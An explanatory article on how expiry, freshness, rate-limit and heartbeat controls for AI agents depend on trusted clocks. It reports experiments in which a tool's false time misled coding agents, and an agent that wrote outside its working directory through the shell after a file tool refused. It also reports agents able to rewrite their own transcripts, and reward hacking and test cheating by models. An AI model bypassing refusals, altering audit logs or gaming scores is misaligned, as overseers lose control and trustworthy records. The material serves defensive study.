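# Trusted time as a hidden assumption in runtime controls for autonomous agents

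## How expiry, freshness and rate limits depend on a clock

Runtime controls are checks that limit what an autonomous agent can do while it works. An agent here is a program that takes actions, such as editing files, calling other services or placing orders, with little or no human approval of each step. Most current agents consist of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and supplies its context. People who deploy agents commonly give them credentials that expire after some minutes, require approvals that lapse at the end of the day, cap their calls per hour, and have a monitor raise an alarm if an agent stops reporting.

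Expiry, freshness and rate-limit checks all read a clock. The checker is the program or service that decides whether a time-dependent control allows an action. It either compares its clock with a time written in a credential or message, or measures how long something has taken. If the clock is wrong, the checker can give the wrong answer even when the cryptography is sound and the code has no bugs. A control that is not working fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it allows it. A silent failure is one where the control stops protecting without producing an error or alarm.

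Trusted time is time that a checker can rely on even when somebody would benefit from falsifying it. Designers often assume it without listing it as a requirement. In *Time as an attack surface*, the security consultancy NCC Group says that engineers treat time as trusted infrastructure, and warns that subtle manipulation can bypass authentication or corrupt forensic records without an obvious alarm. Work on agents makes the same assumption. For example, in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, Alqithami (2026) proposes that groups of language-model agents revise an answer only on checkable evidence, some of it timestamped, and takes the current time as given. Computer security researchers have argued about this assumption since at least 1981, and their arguments apply to any program that presents a credential, whether or not a language model controls it.

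### Wall clocks and monotonic clocks

Programs on a computer can usually read two kinds of clock. The wall clock gives the date and time of day, and an administrator or time-synchronization software can set it forward or back. The monotonic clock is a counter that only moves forward. It measures elapsed time but doesn't give the date. It typically starts again when the machine restarts, so its readings can't be compared with those from another machine or from before a reboot.

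Clock skew is the difference between two clocks, or between a clock and true time. Some of it comes from drift, the gradual error of an oscillator that runs slightly fast or slow. An oscillator that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about 1.7 seconds a day. A step is a sudden change in the reading, as when an administrator corrects the clock by hand.

Programmers can measure a duration with either clock, and the mistake of using the wall clock survives testing because it gives the right answer nearly all the time. Cloudflare, which answers domain-name (DNS) queries for its customers' websites, made this mistake in software that timed its internal resolvers so that it could favour the quick ones. The software read the wall clock before and after each query and subtracted. At midnight UTC on 1 January 2017, a leap second, an extra second that keeps civil time in line with the Earth's rotation,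 caused the wall clocks on some of Cloudflare's machines to go back by a second. The resolvers normally answered within a few milliseconds, so a query in progress at that moment appeared to have taken a negative amount of time.

A single negative measurement did no harm, because the software averaged many. Graham-Cumming explains in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* that after a few of them the average itself went negative, and the software passed it to a random-number function that aborts on negative input. He gives the root cause as "the belief that time cannot go backwards". Go, the language the software was written in, offered no monotonic clock at the time. At its peak the fault affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare, on a small number of machines across 102 data centres. Engineers confirmed the problem after 34 minutes and had a fix running worldwide by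 06:45. The fix made the software discard its record of a resolver's speed whenever a measurement came out negative.

The outage was visible because the clock step produced an impossible number. A forward step of one second would have made a fast resolver look slow for a while, and the software would have kept running with a plausible but false figure.

### Expiry and not-before times

Expiry is the time after which a checker no longer accepts a credential, approval or licence. A not-before time is the time before which it does not accept one. The issuer writes these as wall-clock times and signs them, and the checker compares them with its own wall clock. Because two machines seldom agree exactly, administrators configure a tolerance, the amount of clock skew the checker forgives. With a tolerance τ, the checker accepts a token when its clock reading c satisfies

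not-before − τ ≤ c < expiry + τ.

The reading c is the true time t plus the clock's error e, which is negative if the clock is slow. In true time, then, the checker accepts the token when

not-before − τ − e ≤ t < expiry + τ − e.

A constant clock error shifts the whole period without changing its length. The period starts and ends later if the clock is behind and earlier if it is ahead.

Suppose a service issues a token at 12:00 that expires at 12:15. The checker allows one minute of tolerance, and its clock is 40 minutes behind. If it checks only expiry, it accepts the token until its clock reads 12:16, when the true time is 12:56. The token therefore works for 56 minutes instead of 15. The rightful holder notices nothing wrong, because the token works for its whole intended life, but someone who steals it at 12:30 can still use it.

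If the token also has a not-before time of 12:00, the checker refuses it at issue, when the checker's clock reads 11:20, and keeps refusing it until that clock reads 11:59, which happens at 12:39 true time. The holder asks for a new token, and the checker refuses that as well. Somebody complains, and an administrator finds the clock error. The refusal at 12:00 exposes a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. But if the clock is not corrected, the checker still accepts the old token from 12:39 to 12:56, and all 17 minutes fall after the token should have expired.

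A generous tolerance removes that benefit. If the tolerance is five minutes and the clock is five minutes slow, the checker accepts a new token at once, so nobody complains, and it keeps accepting the token until ten minutes after expiry.

Whether a token expires on time depends on the skew between the issuer's clock and the checker's. Suppose one machine both issues and checks a 15-minute token, and its clock is 40 minutes slow. A token issued at 12:00 true time is stamped as valid from 11:20 to 11:35, but it still lasts exactly 15 minutes because the same error applies at issue and at checking. This holds only if the error stays constant during the token's life. If someone sets the clock back into that window after the token has expired, the machine will accept the token again.

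### Freshness, rate limits and heartbeats

Freshness is the assurance that a message is recent and not a replay of an old one. The simplest way to get it is a signed timestamp. The checker subtracts the timestamp from its own clock reading and accepts the message if the difference is below some threshold. This is expiry with the lifetime chosen by the receiver, and it fails in the same way, since a checker whose clock is slow can accept old messages as new. Some checkers also refuse timestamps that lie in the future, which acts as a not-before check.

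A rate limit caps the number of actions in a period. The simplest checker counts actions in each hour of the wall clock and resets the count to zero when the hour changes. For example, an agent with a cap of 100 calls an hour might use all of them by 12:10. If the clock then jumps from 12:10 to 13:00, the count resets and the agent can make another 100 calls, for a total of 200 within one real hour. The log shows 100 calls in the hour from 12:00 and 100 in the hour from 13:00, so the agent appears to have stayed within the limit.

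With a monotonic clock, changing the date cannot shorten a rate-limit period. The checker notes the clock reading when a period begins and starts the next one after 3,600 seconds have elapsed. However, a restart wipes the count unless the checker saves it. Servers that enforce a shared limit also cannot compare their monotonic readings, so they need either a shared counter on one machine or a wall clock.

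Heartbeats are signals whose absence raises an alarm. The monitor records when the last one arrived and computes the time since then. If the monitor's clock stops, the computed gap stops growing, and the agent can be silent for a week without any alarm. This failure is the hardest in this group to detect by observation, because a working monitor also raises no alarm while heartbeats arrive on time.

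The table below assumes that only the checker's clock is wrong, that the rate limit and the heartbeat use the wall clock, and that each control works alone. In the expiry, not-before and freshness rows, a slow clock reads behind true time and a fast clock reads ahead of it. A constant error does not affect the rate limit or the heartbeat, so in those two rows a slow clock is one that steadily loses time and a fast clock is one that steadily gains it. For a heartbeat, failing closed means a false alarm.

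| Control | Slow | Fast | Stopped | Stepped forward | Stepped back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Open: accepts expired tokens. Silent. | Closed: refuses valid tokens. Users notice. | Open: tokens valid at the stop never expire. Silent. | Closed: refuses valid tokens. Users notice. | Open: expired tokens work again. Silent. |
| Not-before time | Closed: refuses new tokens. Users notice. | Open: accepts tokens too early. Silent. | Closed: refuses every token with a later start. Users notice. | Open: accepts tokens too early. Silent. | Closed: refuses new tokens. Users notice. |
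| Timestamp freshness (age limit only) | Open: old messages look recent. Silent. | Closed: new messages look old. Users notice. | Open: messages stop ageing. Silent. | Closed: new messages look old. Users notice. | Open: replays of old messages pass. Silent. |
| Fixed hourly limit | Closed: the hour lasts too long. Hard to notice if the error is small. | Open: the hour ends too soon. Silent. | Closed: the counter never resets. Users notice once they reach the cap. | Open: the counter resets early. Silent. | Closed if the counter waits for the next hour, and busy users notice. Open and silent if any change of hour resets it. |
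| Heartbeat | Open: the alarm comes late. Silent. | Closed: false alarms. Operators notice. | Open: the alarm never comes. Silent. | Closed: one false alarm. Operators notice. | Open: the alarm waits for the clock to catch up. Silent. |

Expiry and not-before times have opposite entries in every column. If people are presenting new tokens, a checker that applies both will therefore tend to refuse somebody whenever its clock is badly wrong and the error exceeds the tolerance. Hourly limits and heartbeats are not paired with a check that has the opposite entries.

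### The dispute over timestamps

Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, made the original case for using time in authentication. They showed that timestamps prevent an attacker who obtains a key that two parties once used to communicate from replaying it later. The timestamps also removed the need for a two-step handshake. *A key distribution protocol using event markers* addresses the same sort of replay without requiring the parties "to maintain an absolute sense of time".

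Kerberos, the authentication system that MIT built for its campus network, uses timestamps to check that requests are fresh. A user's machine obtains a ticket from a central server and presents it to another server, such as a file server, along with an authenticator, which is a short encrypted message containing the user's name, network address and a timestamp. The file server treats the request as fraudulent if the timestamp differs from its own clock by more than the permitted skew. An authenticator was typically valid for five minutes.

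In *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System*, Bellovin and Merritt (1990) called this reliance on timestamps Kerberos's most serious weakness. They argued that an attacker could replay an authenticator within five minutes by preparing everything before capturing it, though defenders of the protocol had called this unlikely. The original design called for each server to store every live authenticator and reject any reuse, but nobody had implemented this. Unix servers commonly started a separate process for each request, and those processes had no convenient way to share a record of the authenticators they had received.

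Their second objection concerned the clock. A host misled about the time will accept a stale authenticator "without any trouble at all", and several of the time protocols then in use had no authentication. They also doubted the logic of building an authentication service on a secure time service, since the time service has to authenticate itself somehow. They concluded that Kerberos required mutual trust among four parties, the fourth being the time server.

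Bellovin and Merritt proposed challenge and response as a replacement. The server sends a nonce, a value used once so that the recipient can recognise a repeated message without a clock. The client returns some function of the nonce, which proves that it holds the right key at that moment. They acknowledged that each use of a ticket would take an extra pair of messages, that single-message exchanges would become impossible, and that every server would have to store its outstanding challenges. They thought that storing challenges might be no more of a burden than storing authenticators. However, a Kerberos server that loses its authenticators fails open, continuing to work with less protection, whereas a server that loses its challenges fails closed, because it cannot authenticate anyone. This difference probably helps to explain why nobody implemented the caching.

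Li Gong's *A Security Risk of Depending on Synchronized Clocks* (1992) shifted attention from the receiver's clock to the sender's. A sender whose clock runs ahead stamps messages with future times. An attacker who intercepts such a message can hold it until the stamped time, when the receiver will accept it as fresh. Correcting the sender's clock in the meantime does not prevent this, because the message already exists. An operator who corrects a fast clock therefore also has to revoke whatever the machine signed while the clock was wrong, or wait for it to expire. In 1994, Raphael Yahalom made the more general complaint that some sites in large open systems may have wrong clocks through malice or incompetence.

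Neuman and Stubblebine (1993), in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, defended timestamps as necessary in protocols that let a client authenticate many times without making a new request each time. Davis and Geer (1995), in *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift*, proposed a minor change to Kerberos, consistent with the existing protocol, that relaxed the need for synchronized clocks. A timestamp from an honest machine with a slow clock looks just like a replay, so each extra minute of clock error that a server tolerates gives an attacker another minute to replay a message. Critics and defenders of timestamps could agree on most of the facts, but they disagreed about whether saving messages was worth this risk.

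### Leases, and which errors do harm

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) works out which clock errors are dangerous when two machines time the same lease. A lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited period. In the paper's design, a file server lets a client keep a copy of a file and promises not to let anyone change the original without the client's approval for a set term, such as ten seconds. If the client crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change. Based on file-access figures from a working system, a ten-second term kept the load on the server within 5 percent of what an unlimited term would give.

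Two clock errors break the promise. If the server's clock runs fast, the server allows a change while the client still treats its copy as valid. If the client's clock runs slow, the client keeps using a lease that the server treats as expired. The opposite errors, a slow server clock or a fast client clock, only make the client renew earlier than it needs to, which adds some traffic. Whether a clock should err fast or slow therefore depends on whether its machine must stop using the data when the lease expires or wait for the lease to expire before allowing a change.

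Gray and Cheriton also built in an allowance for skew, and it works in the opposite direction from the tolerance on a token. The client counts its lease as lasting

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε),

where t_s is the term that the server granted, m_prop the time a message takes to travel, m_proc the time a machine takes to process it, and ε the allowance for uncertainty in the clocks. The uncertainty shortens the client's right. In the token example it lengthened the holder's right by a minute. Both are reasonable choices, but the token's tolerance favours access and the lease's allowance favours safety.

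The two machines do not have to agree on the time of day if the server sends the lease term as a duration, "ten seconds" instead of "until 12:00:10". Their wall clocks can be 40 minutes apart and they can still honour a ten-second lease, as long as neither clock drifts by more than a known amount. This does not usually work for a token, because its holder may present it to a checker that has never seen it and so has no record of when the 15 minutes began.

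Gray and Cheriton regarded clock failures as much rarer than crashes and lost messages, and easy to detect if messages carry timestamps. Their judgement concerns accidental failures. Barbara Liskov was more cautious in 1991. She argued that because clock synchronization works only with high probability, algorithms should preferably depend on it for performance rather than correctness, though depending on it for correctness is sometimes appropriate. An expiry check with no other safeguard depends on the clock for correctness. So does a heartbeat, an example of what Gray and Cheriton describe at the end of their paper as drawing conclusions from the passage of time, possibly without any communication.

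### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes remote attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In remote attestation, a device called the attester sends signed evidence about its own software to a verifier. The verifier judges the evidence and issues a result, which a relying party uses to decide whether to deal with the device. Old evidence is unreliable because an attacker may have taken over the device since it was produced. The RFC describes three ways to establish that evidence is recent, and each requires trust in something different.

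With timestamps, the attester signs the time at which it generated the evidence, and the verifier checks that

(verifier's time now) − (attester's time of generation) < threshold.

The two terms come from different clocks, so the threshold has to cover the largest skew the verifier will permit, and the verifier has to trust the attester's clock and whatever keeps it synchronized. Many protected processor environments have no clock of their own and can only read an external one, which they cannot trust. The inequality also sets no lower bound on the difference, so evidence stamped in the future gives a negative value and passes. Gong worried about this case, and an implementer who wants to exclude it has to add a second condition.

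Nonces leave the timekeeping to the party that does the judging. The verifier sends an unpredictable value, the attester signs it along with the evidence, and the verifier checks that

(verifier's time now) − (verifier's time of sending the nonce) < threshold.

Both terms now come from the same machine, so skew between machines no longer matters and a monotonic clock is enough. The verifier has to trust its own measure of elapsed time, its memory of the nonce and the nonce's unpredictability. This method also needs an extra round trip. A correct nonce proves that the attester signed after the nonce existed, but the attester may have measured the signed values hours earlier, for example at start-up. To bound the age of those values, the verifier has to add the attester's own figure for the time between measuring and signing, which means trusting the attester's clock again, though only to measure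 a duration.

With epoch identifiers, only the distributor needs a clock. It sends out a new identifier at intervals, the attester includes the latest one in its evidence, and the verifier compares it with the latest one it has received. The verifier normally keeps a short list of recent identifiers so that it does not reject good evidence merely because a new identifier reached one party before the other. It also has much less to store than with nonces, since one identifier serves any number of devices.

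Epoch identifiers are most vulnerable during delivery. An attacker who can alter them can hold all the participants in one epoch indefinitely, which the IETF document describes as "effectively freezing time". One who can drop them can keep a single machine in a past epoch, and one who can delay them can get old evidence accepted as fresh. Integrity protection with proof of origin mitigates tampering, and a channel that can detect missing or reordered messages deals with dropping and reordering, but neither prevents delay.

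A designer can also combine nonces with timestamps. If two machines have trustworthy clocks that disagree, they can measure the offset with one nonce exchange and use ordinary timestamps afterwards. The IETF draft *Epoch Markers* (2026) defines concrete formats for the identifiers and names the distributor the Epoch Bell. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* describes a toolkit in which one agent can bypass any stored result of an earlier check by demanding that another agent sign a fresh 16-byte nonce.

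### Devices with no trusted time

Nonces and epochs both need a connection at the moment of checking. In *Raytime*, Christian Amsüss (2024) considers a device that has neither a connection nor a reliable clock. In his example, a university has placed a scientific instrument in a remote valley without phone reception. Students visit once a week with time-limited tokens obtained before setting out. Any repair involves switching the instrument off, which makes it lose track of the time. If a student then presents a token that expires on Friday, the instrument cannot determine whether Friday has passed.

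The instrument can refuse or accept the student's token. Refusing is safe but may leave the instrument useless. In the secure procedure, the instrument would issue a nonce, and the student would carry it back into range of the authorization server, exchange it for a token that confirms the nonce, and bring that token back up the valley. Amsüss writes for owners who find this unacceptable and prefer availability, and he tries to preserve as much security as that choice allows.

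The device keeps a lower bound on the current time but no upper bound, like a ray in geometry, which gives the scheme its name. It can therefore be sure that a token has expired but never that one is still valid, so it rejects tokens whose expiry is before the lower bound and accepts all others. While the power is on, the device advances the bound slightly more slowly than real time so that it doesn't reject newly issued tokens. When it receives a token from its own authorization server with an issue time later than the bound, it moves the bound up to that time. Since the bound never moves back, a reading that is wrongly late could shut out holders of valid tokens for a long time. Amsüss therefore recommends taking times only from the authorization server, and possibly also from the build date of the latest firmware.

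This limits the use of an expired token in two ways. The token works only for as many hours of operation as it had left, so a five-day rental token works for at most about 120 hours with the power on, even if those hours come much later. It also stops working as soon as anyone uses the device with a token issued after the old one expired. Both limits require the device to save its bound to permanent memory. Frequent writes wear out the memory, while infrequent writes give the holder of an old token some extra time whenever the device loses power.

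The draft expired in April 2025 with several questions open, including whether a token should specify if the clock-skew allowance counts for or against the user. Leases and ordinary tokens differ on this point. The scheme does not cover not-before times. A device that has just regained power has no upper bound on the current time, so if it favours availability, it has to accept every not-before time. It then loses the one check that exposed the slow clock in the token example.

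## Tests of whether coding agents can be given a false date

Language models have no clock, so a coding agent has to get the date from elsewhere. The harness can write it into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A tool can include the time in its result. The agent can also run a shell command such as `date`, which prints the date and time from the machine's clock. In each case, the model receives the date as text alongside the rest of its input.

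The system prompt and the shell command often take the date from the same clock. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined chat templates, the code that ships with a model and arranges messages into the model's input format. The templates of many recent open models, including some from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, insert a date, and almost all of these read the host's clock at each request. Anyone who can set that clock can therefore change both dates at once, though a time returned by a tool can come from any source.

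*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false date changes what coding agents do. The test is part of a larger comparison of agents with operating systems, which took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in current agents. An operating system keeps a clock that ordinary programs can read but not set. Agents have no such clock, and anyone who can place text in the prompt or a tool's result may be able to set the date. Existing classifications of attacks on agents have no category for time, and Li and colleagues found the gap only because the textbooks list a system clock.

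### Decisions that depend on the agent's date

Li and colleagues name three kinds of decision that depend on what date the agent believes it is. One concerns validity windows, the periods during which a credential or certificate is valid. If the agent's date is too early, an expired certificate appears valid, just as it would to a checker with a slow clock. An agent responsible for renewing certificates may then leave the expired one in place.

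Time-gated policies allow an action only at certain times. A common example is a change freeze, when an organisation forbids changes to its running systems, often around a holiday or product launch. An agent working from a date that is too late may treat the freeze as over and deploy new software early, just as a checker with a fast clock accepts a token before its not-before time.

A coding agent's transcript, the file that stores its messages and tool calls, is also its audit log. If a false date led to wrong times in the transcript, actions would appear in the wrong order, and an investigator might conclude that a deployment was approved in advance when the approval came afterward.

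For certificates and change freezes, the agent does the check itself: it reads a date and a rule, then decides what to do. The harm from a mistake depends on whether anything else checks the time. If an agent wrongly believes a certificate is valid, but the server compares the certificate with its own clock, the agent will get an error. If a change freeze exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, nothing else checks the date.

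### The experiment and its results

Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and had no route to the internet. The agents ran unattended. A local relay connected all three harnesses to one OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, so Claude Code and Gemini CLI were not running their own makers' models. After each run the researchers inspected the container directly, because a tool's output can be wrong. In another of their tests, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

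In the note condition, a file contained a false date, and the agent had to deal with either a certificate renewal or a change freeze. Each task was run five times with each of three harnesses, for a total of 30 runs. In the tool condition, a tool returned a false time in 15 runs, five with each harness. In another 15 runs, which served as controls, the tool returned the true time.

The false date in the note changed no decisions in 30 runs, while the false time from the tool misled the agents in all 15 runs that used it. The agents used the correct date in the 15 control runs, so the tool's false answer caused the wrong dates. Before the experiment, Li and colleagues had concluded from documentation that any text could set an agent's date, but afterwards they described the threat as narrower.

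The note failed because the agents ran `date` and used the system clock. In the tool condition, they accepted the tool's answer without checking it against a second source. Both results may come from a habit of preferring a live reading to a written date. The habit is sensible, because a date in a file is normally the date the file was written, while a time tool is meant to report the current time. It gives the right answer as long as the live source is accurate, but an agent with no shell may have only one live source.

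The experiment did not test a false date in the system prompt or a false system clock. An agent can check the date in its prompt by running `date`, but if the system clock is wrong, `date` will return the wrong date.

### What 60 runs can support

With only a few runs per condition, a unanimous result still leaves room for exceptions. Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way of putting bounds on a proportion that works for small samples. When all n runs come out the same way, the 95% interval allows a true rate of exceptions as high as

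z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For five runs this is 43%, so after five successes the true success rate could be as low as 57%, the figure they quote. They therefore report that no exception occurred in five runs, and never that a result always holds. The same formula gives 20% for 15 runs and 11% for 30. Agents could therefore accept a tool's false time in as few as 80% of runs, and could act on a false note in up to 11%, which would be far too high a failure rate for a control that guards deployments.

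These bounds also assume that the runs are independent draws from one population. All 60 runs used the same model, so they measure how consistently that model behaves on these tasks with these harness versions. More repetitions would narrow the interval but would not test a different model, or a note that gives a reason to distrust the system clock.

### Why running `date` is not a safeguard

The agents checked the system clock because the model chose to, not because the harnesses required it, and the model's choices vary with the harness. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked the agents to fetch a page from an internal host. The agent reached it in all five runs under Codex CLI and in one of five under Gemini CLI, but never tried under Claude Code. Since the model was the same throughout, the researchers attribute the difference to the system prompt and tools that each harness supplies.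 An ordinary software update could therefore stop an agent from running `date` without anyone changing a security setting. The failure would be silent because the agent would keep deploying and renewing as before.

Li and colleagues judge such protections by the criteria for a reference monitor, which James Anderson set out in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks programs' attempts to use resources. It must be non-bypassable, so that every attempt goes through it; tamper-proof, so that the programs it governs cannot change it; and verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

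An instruction such as "check the date before you deploy" fails on all three counts: the model may not follow it, untrusted text in the same input can override it, and its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can establish in advance. A model's unprompted habit of running `date` is weaker still, because no instruction requires it.

Their remedy is for the harness to supply the time through a channel that the model cannot override, and to evaluate time-dependent checks outside the model. For a change freeze, a program would check its own clock and refuse any deployment before the freeze ended, whatever date the agent believed it was.

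They describe the operating system's solution as a monotonic clock that the workload cannot write to, together with authenticated time synchronization. The synchronization is necessary because a monotonic clock does not give the date, which the harness needs to enforce a freeze that ends on 2 January. Any weakness in the source of the date is therefore also a weakness in the harness.

A check outside the model is also not enough if the agent can bypass it. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the agent's working directory, but in all five of Li and colleagues' runs with the real model, the agent wrote a file outside it through the shell. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. A freeze check inside one deployment tool would have the same weakness. The check would be safer on the server that receives the deployment, because every deployment has to reach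 that server.

Transcript timestamps followed the system clock in all 15 runs that Li and colleagues examined, so false dates in text did not affect them. But Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when running in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A better clock would not prevent this, so the researchers call for an append-only audit log outside the agent.

"Time is not the most urgent agent threat", Li and colleagues write, and they put a trusted clock in the lowest of their three priority classes, below trustworthy audit logs and the ability to undo a half-finished task. They rank problems by how many missing or altered mechanisms each one covers, not by estimated damage, and the textbooks list only four mechanisms for time. The low priority is still reasonable for coding agents, because an attacker who controls a tool's output can try to insert instructions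 as well as a false time, and instructions can do more harm.

### How well models use a true date

Even if the harness supplies the right time, a model that makes the decision itself has to use that time correctly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models do this unreliably.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. They asked for the current year directly, which gives what they call the declarative year. They also had models continue phrases of the form "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of past-tense verbs with that of present and future ones. The associative year is the earliest year for which the past tense is less likely. For models trained to follow instructions, both measures fell within a year of the end of the data used in the later stage of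 training.

A model without a date in its prompt therefore underestimates the current date, and the error grows for as long as the model stays in use. If it has to check whether a certificate from last year has expired, it is more likely to wrongly accept the certificate than to wrongly reject it.

A date in the prompt corrects only part of this. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the system prompt, the declarative year changed as intended in 94.6% of cases across 351 target years, but the associative year did so in only 1.7%. Further training on data with shifted years matched the associative year to the target in one of eight models, and direct edits to the weights could move either year but not both together. It is not yet known whether this matters for controls. Choosing between "was" and "will be" is very different from making a decision about a certificate, and in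 the control runs of Li and colleagues a much newer model used the date it received without trouble. Still, the result means that a model's correct answer about the year is weak evidence that it will reason from that year.

The date can also change a model's behaviour on tasks that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues ran six models on four standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and programming, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Replacing one plausible date from 2024 to 2026 with another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall scores moved by about two percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. Setting the date to 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000, which a misconfigured clock can produce, had no larger effect than choosing a date at random.

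This matters for runtime controls that use a model as the judge, because a control tested on one date may behave differently on another. In the same study, changing the date altered the verdicts of a model that was grading answers and affected whether a monitor that reads a model's internal activity raised an alarm. On one small Llama model, between 15 and 32% of previously successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) failed under a different plausible date.

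Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date during an evaluation, logging it and reporting it. None of the eleven evaluation packages they examined fixed it by default. Fixing the date does not suit a deployed agent, because the date soon becomes false. The operator can only log the date the model received and test the control across a range of dates.

### Elapsed time

Models are worse at handling elapsed time than at handling the date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents notice that earlier information has gone stale. They wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. They varied the delay before that question and the subject, which ranged from stock prices to published regulations. Human annotators judged whether the agent should look again or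 answer from the earlier result. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the annotators were confident.

Each model's score was the average of two rates: how often it looked again when people thought it should, and how often it did not when people thought it unnecessary. Without timestamps, the models scored about 50%, which is what random guessing would score. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, and further training on such cases worked better.

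An agent that works under approvals could show the same weakness by checking in the morning that a change is permitted and relying on that answer in the afternoon. It might do this even when its input contains the timestamps needed to notice the delay. A program could calculate the delay reliably by subtracting one timestamp from the other.

Part of the difficulty is that a model receives no signal while time passes. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes two states. In the standby state, the model waits for input and cannot detect the wait. In the active state, it could in theory estimate elapsed time by counting the tokens, or pieces of words, that it produces. This method requires a constant speed that the model has access to. In practice the speed varies with the hardware, the load on it and the network.

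Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long 68 tasks would take them. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual duration and GPT-4o's nearly four times, apparently because they gave the time a person would need. Two smaller open models showed no significant correlation between estimate and duration. Estimates made afterwards were not much better, with GPT-4o estimating 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In multi-step work with tools, some estimates were too low, and GPT-4o reported "30 seconds" for jobs that had run for ten minutes.

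Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and GPT-4o and may guess elapsed time better, but they still cannot observe it directly unless the harness provides it. An instruction to stop after ten minutes therefore needs a timer in the harness. Li and colleagues found that harnesses let an agent set a time limit on an individual tool call, but that the agent itself has no timeout.

### Agents that gain from a false reading

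In the experiment with notes and tools, an outsider supplied the false date and the agent had no reason to prefer it. An agent may also benefit from a wrong measurement. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in 2025 by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a model that altered the timing measurement used to score it. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task as intended.

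Later work found the same behaviour in tasks that were not about timing. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. Every model they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning did it 32 to 170% more often than its predecessor.

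*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested earlier versions of the three coding agents that Li and colleagues used, each with its own maker's model, on programming problems whose tests the agent could read and edit. Outright cheating was rare on the 145 clearly stated problems, with one case for Codex, three for Claude Code and one for Gemini CLI. On nine problems where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, there were four, three and two cases respectively. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is large and suggests that agents cheat more when they cannot pass the tests honestly. An agent whose deadline falls before the end of a change freeze is in a similar position.

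Neither study involved clocks, so neither measures how often an agent would falsify a time or ignore one it had read correctly. They are relevant, though, to whether instructions could prevent this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to exploit particular features of the task, and separately gave them a way to withdraw from a task they could not complete. Each measure reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it.

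## Time limits in authorization systems for AI agents

A check that runs outside the model relies on the dates in the agent's credentials, not on the date the model believes it is. A deployed agent typically presents a token showing that it may act for a user, and sometimes a record that the user approved the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 works on how services check such credentials. It argues that a service should decide whether an action is allowed each time the agent calls a tool, instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start. Checking every call requires many more decisions, most of which involve a clock.

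### The clocks behind one payment

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $500. At 09:00 the user approves the payment, and the approval service records the time. The authorization server then creates an access token with an issue time of 09:01 and an expiry of 09:16. The agent calls the payment tool at 09:10, and the harness signs the request and adds a timestamp.

When a gateway in front of the payment service receives the request, it checks that the token has not expired and that the approval is recent enough. It also looks for an earlier copy of the same signed request, counts the agent's calls in the current minute or day, and searches its copy of the list of revoked tokens. The payment service may check the token again before it moves the money.

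| Check | Whose clock supplies the time | Whose clock the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| Token issue and expiry | Authorization server | Gateway, and the payment service if it checks again |
| Approval age | Approval service | Gateway |
| Replay window | Agent's machine | Gateway |
| Call budget | None | Gateway, or the machine that keeps a shared count |
| Revocation | Revocation service, which dates its list | Gateway, to judge the age of its copy |

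Whereas an error in the authorization server's clock affects only the token's dates, an error in the gateway's clock affects every check in the table at once, so the checks cannot be independent backups for one another.

The location of a check determines which clock it uses. Surapani and colleagues describe six possible locations, from a guard next to the model to the service that owns the resource. A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the resource, which often has only the credential to evaluate. The same trade-off applies to time. A check in the harness reads the clock of the machine on which the agent works. An agent with administrator rights could change that clock, but it normally cannot change the payment service's clock.

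Delegation can make expiry depend on more clocks. Some credentials, such as macaroons, let the holder add restrictions before passing them on. The main agent might give a sub-agent a copy of its token that lasts only five minutes, calculating the new expiry from its own clock. If that clock is slow, the copy may expire before the sub-agent uses it. If the clock is fast, the copy lasts longer than intended, but not past the original token's expiry.

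### Time fields in current specifications

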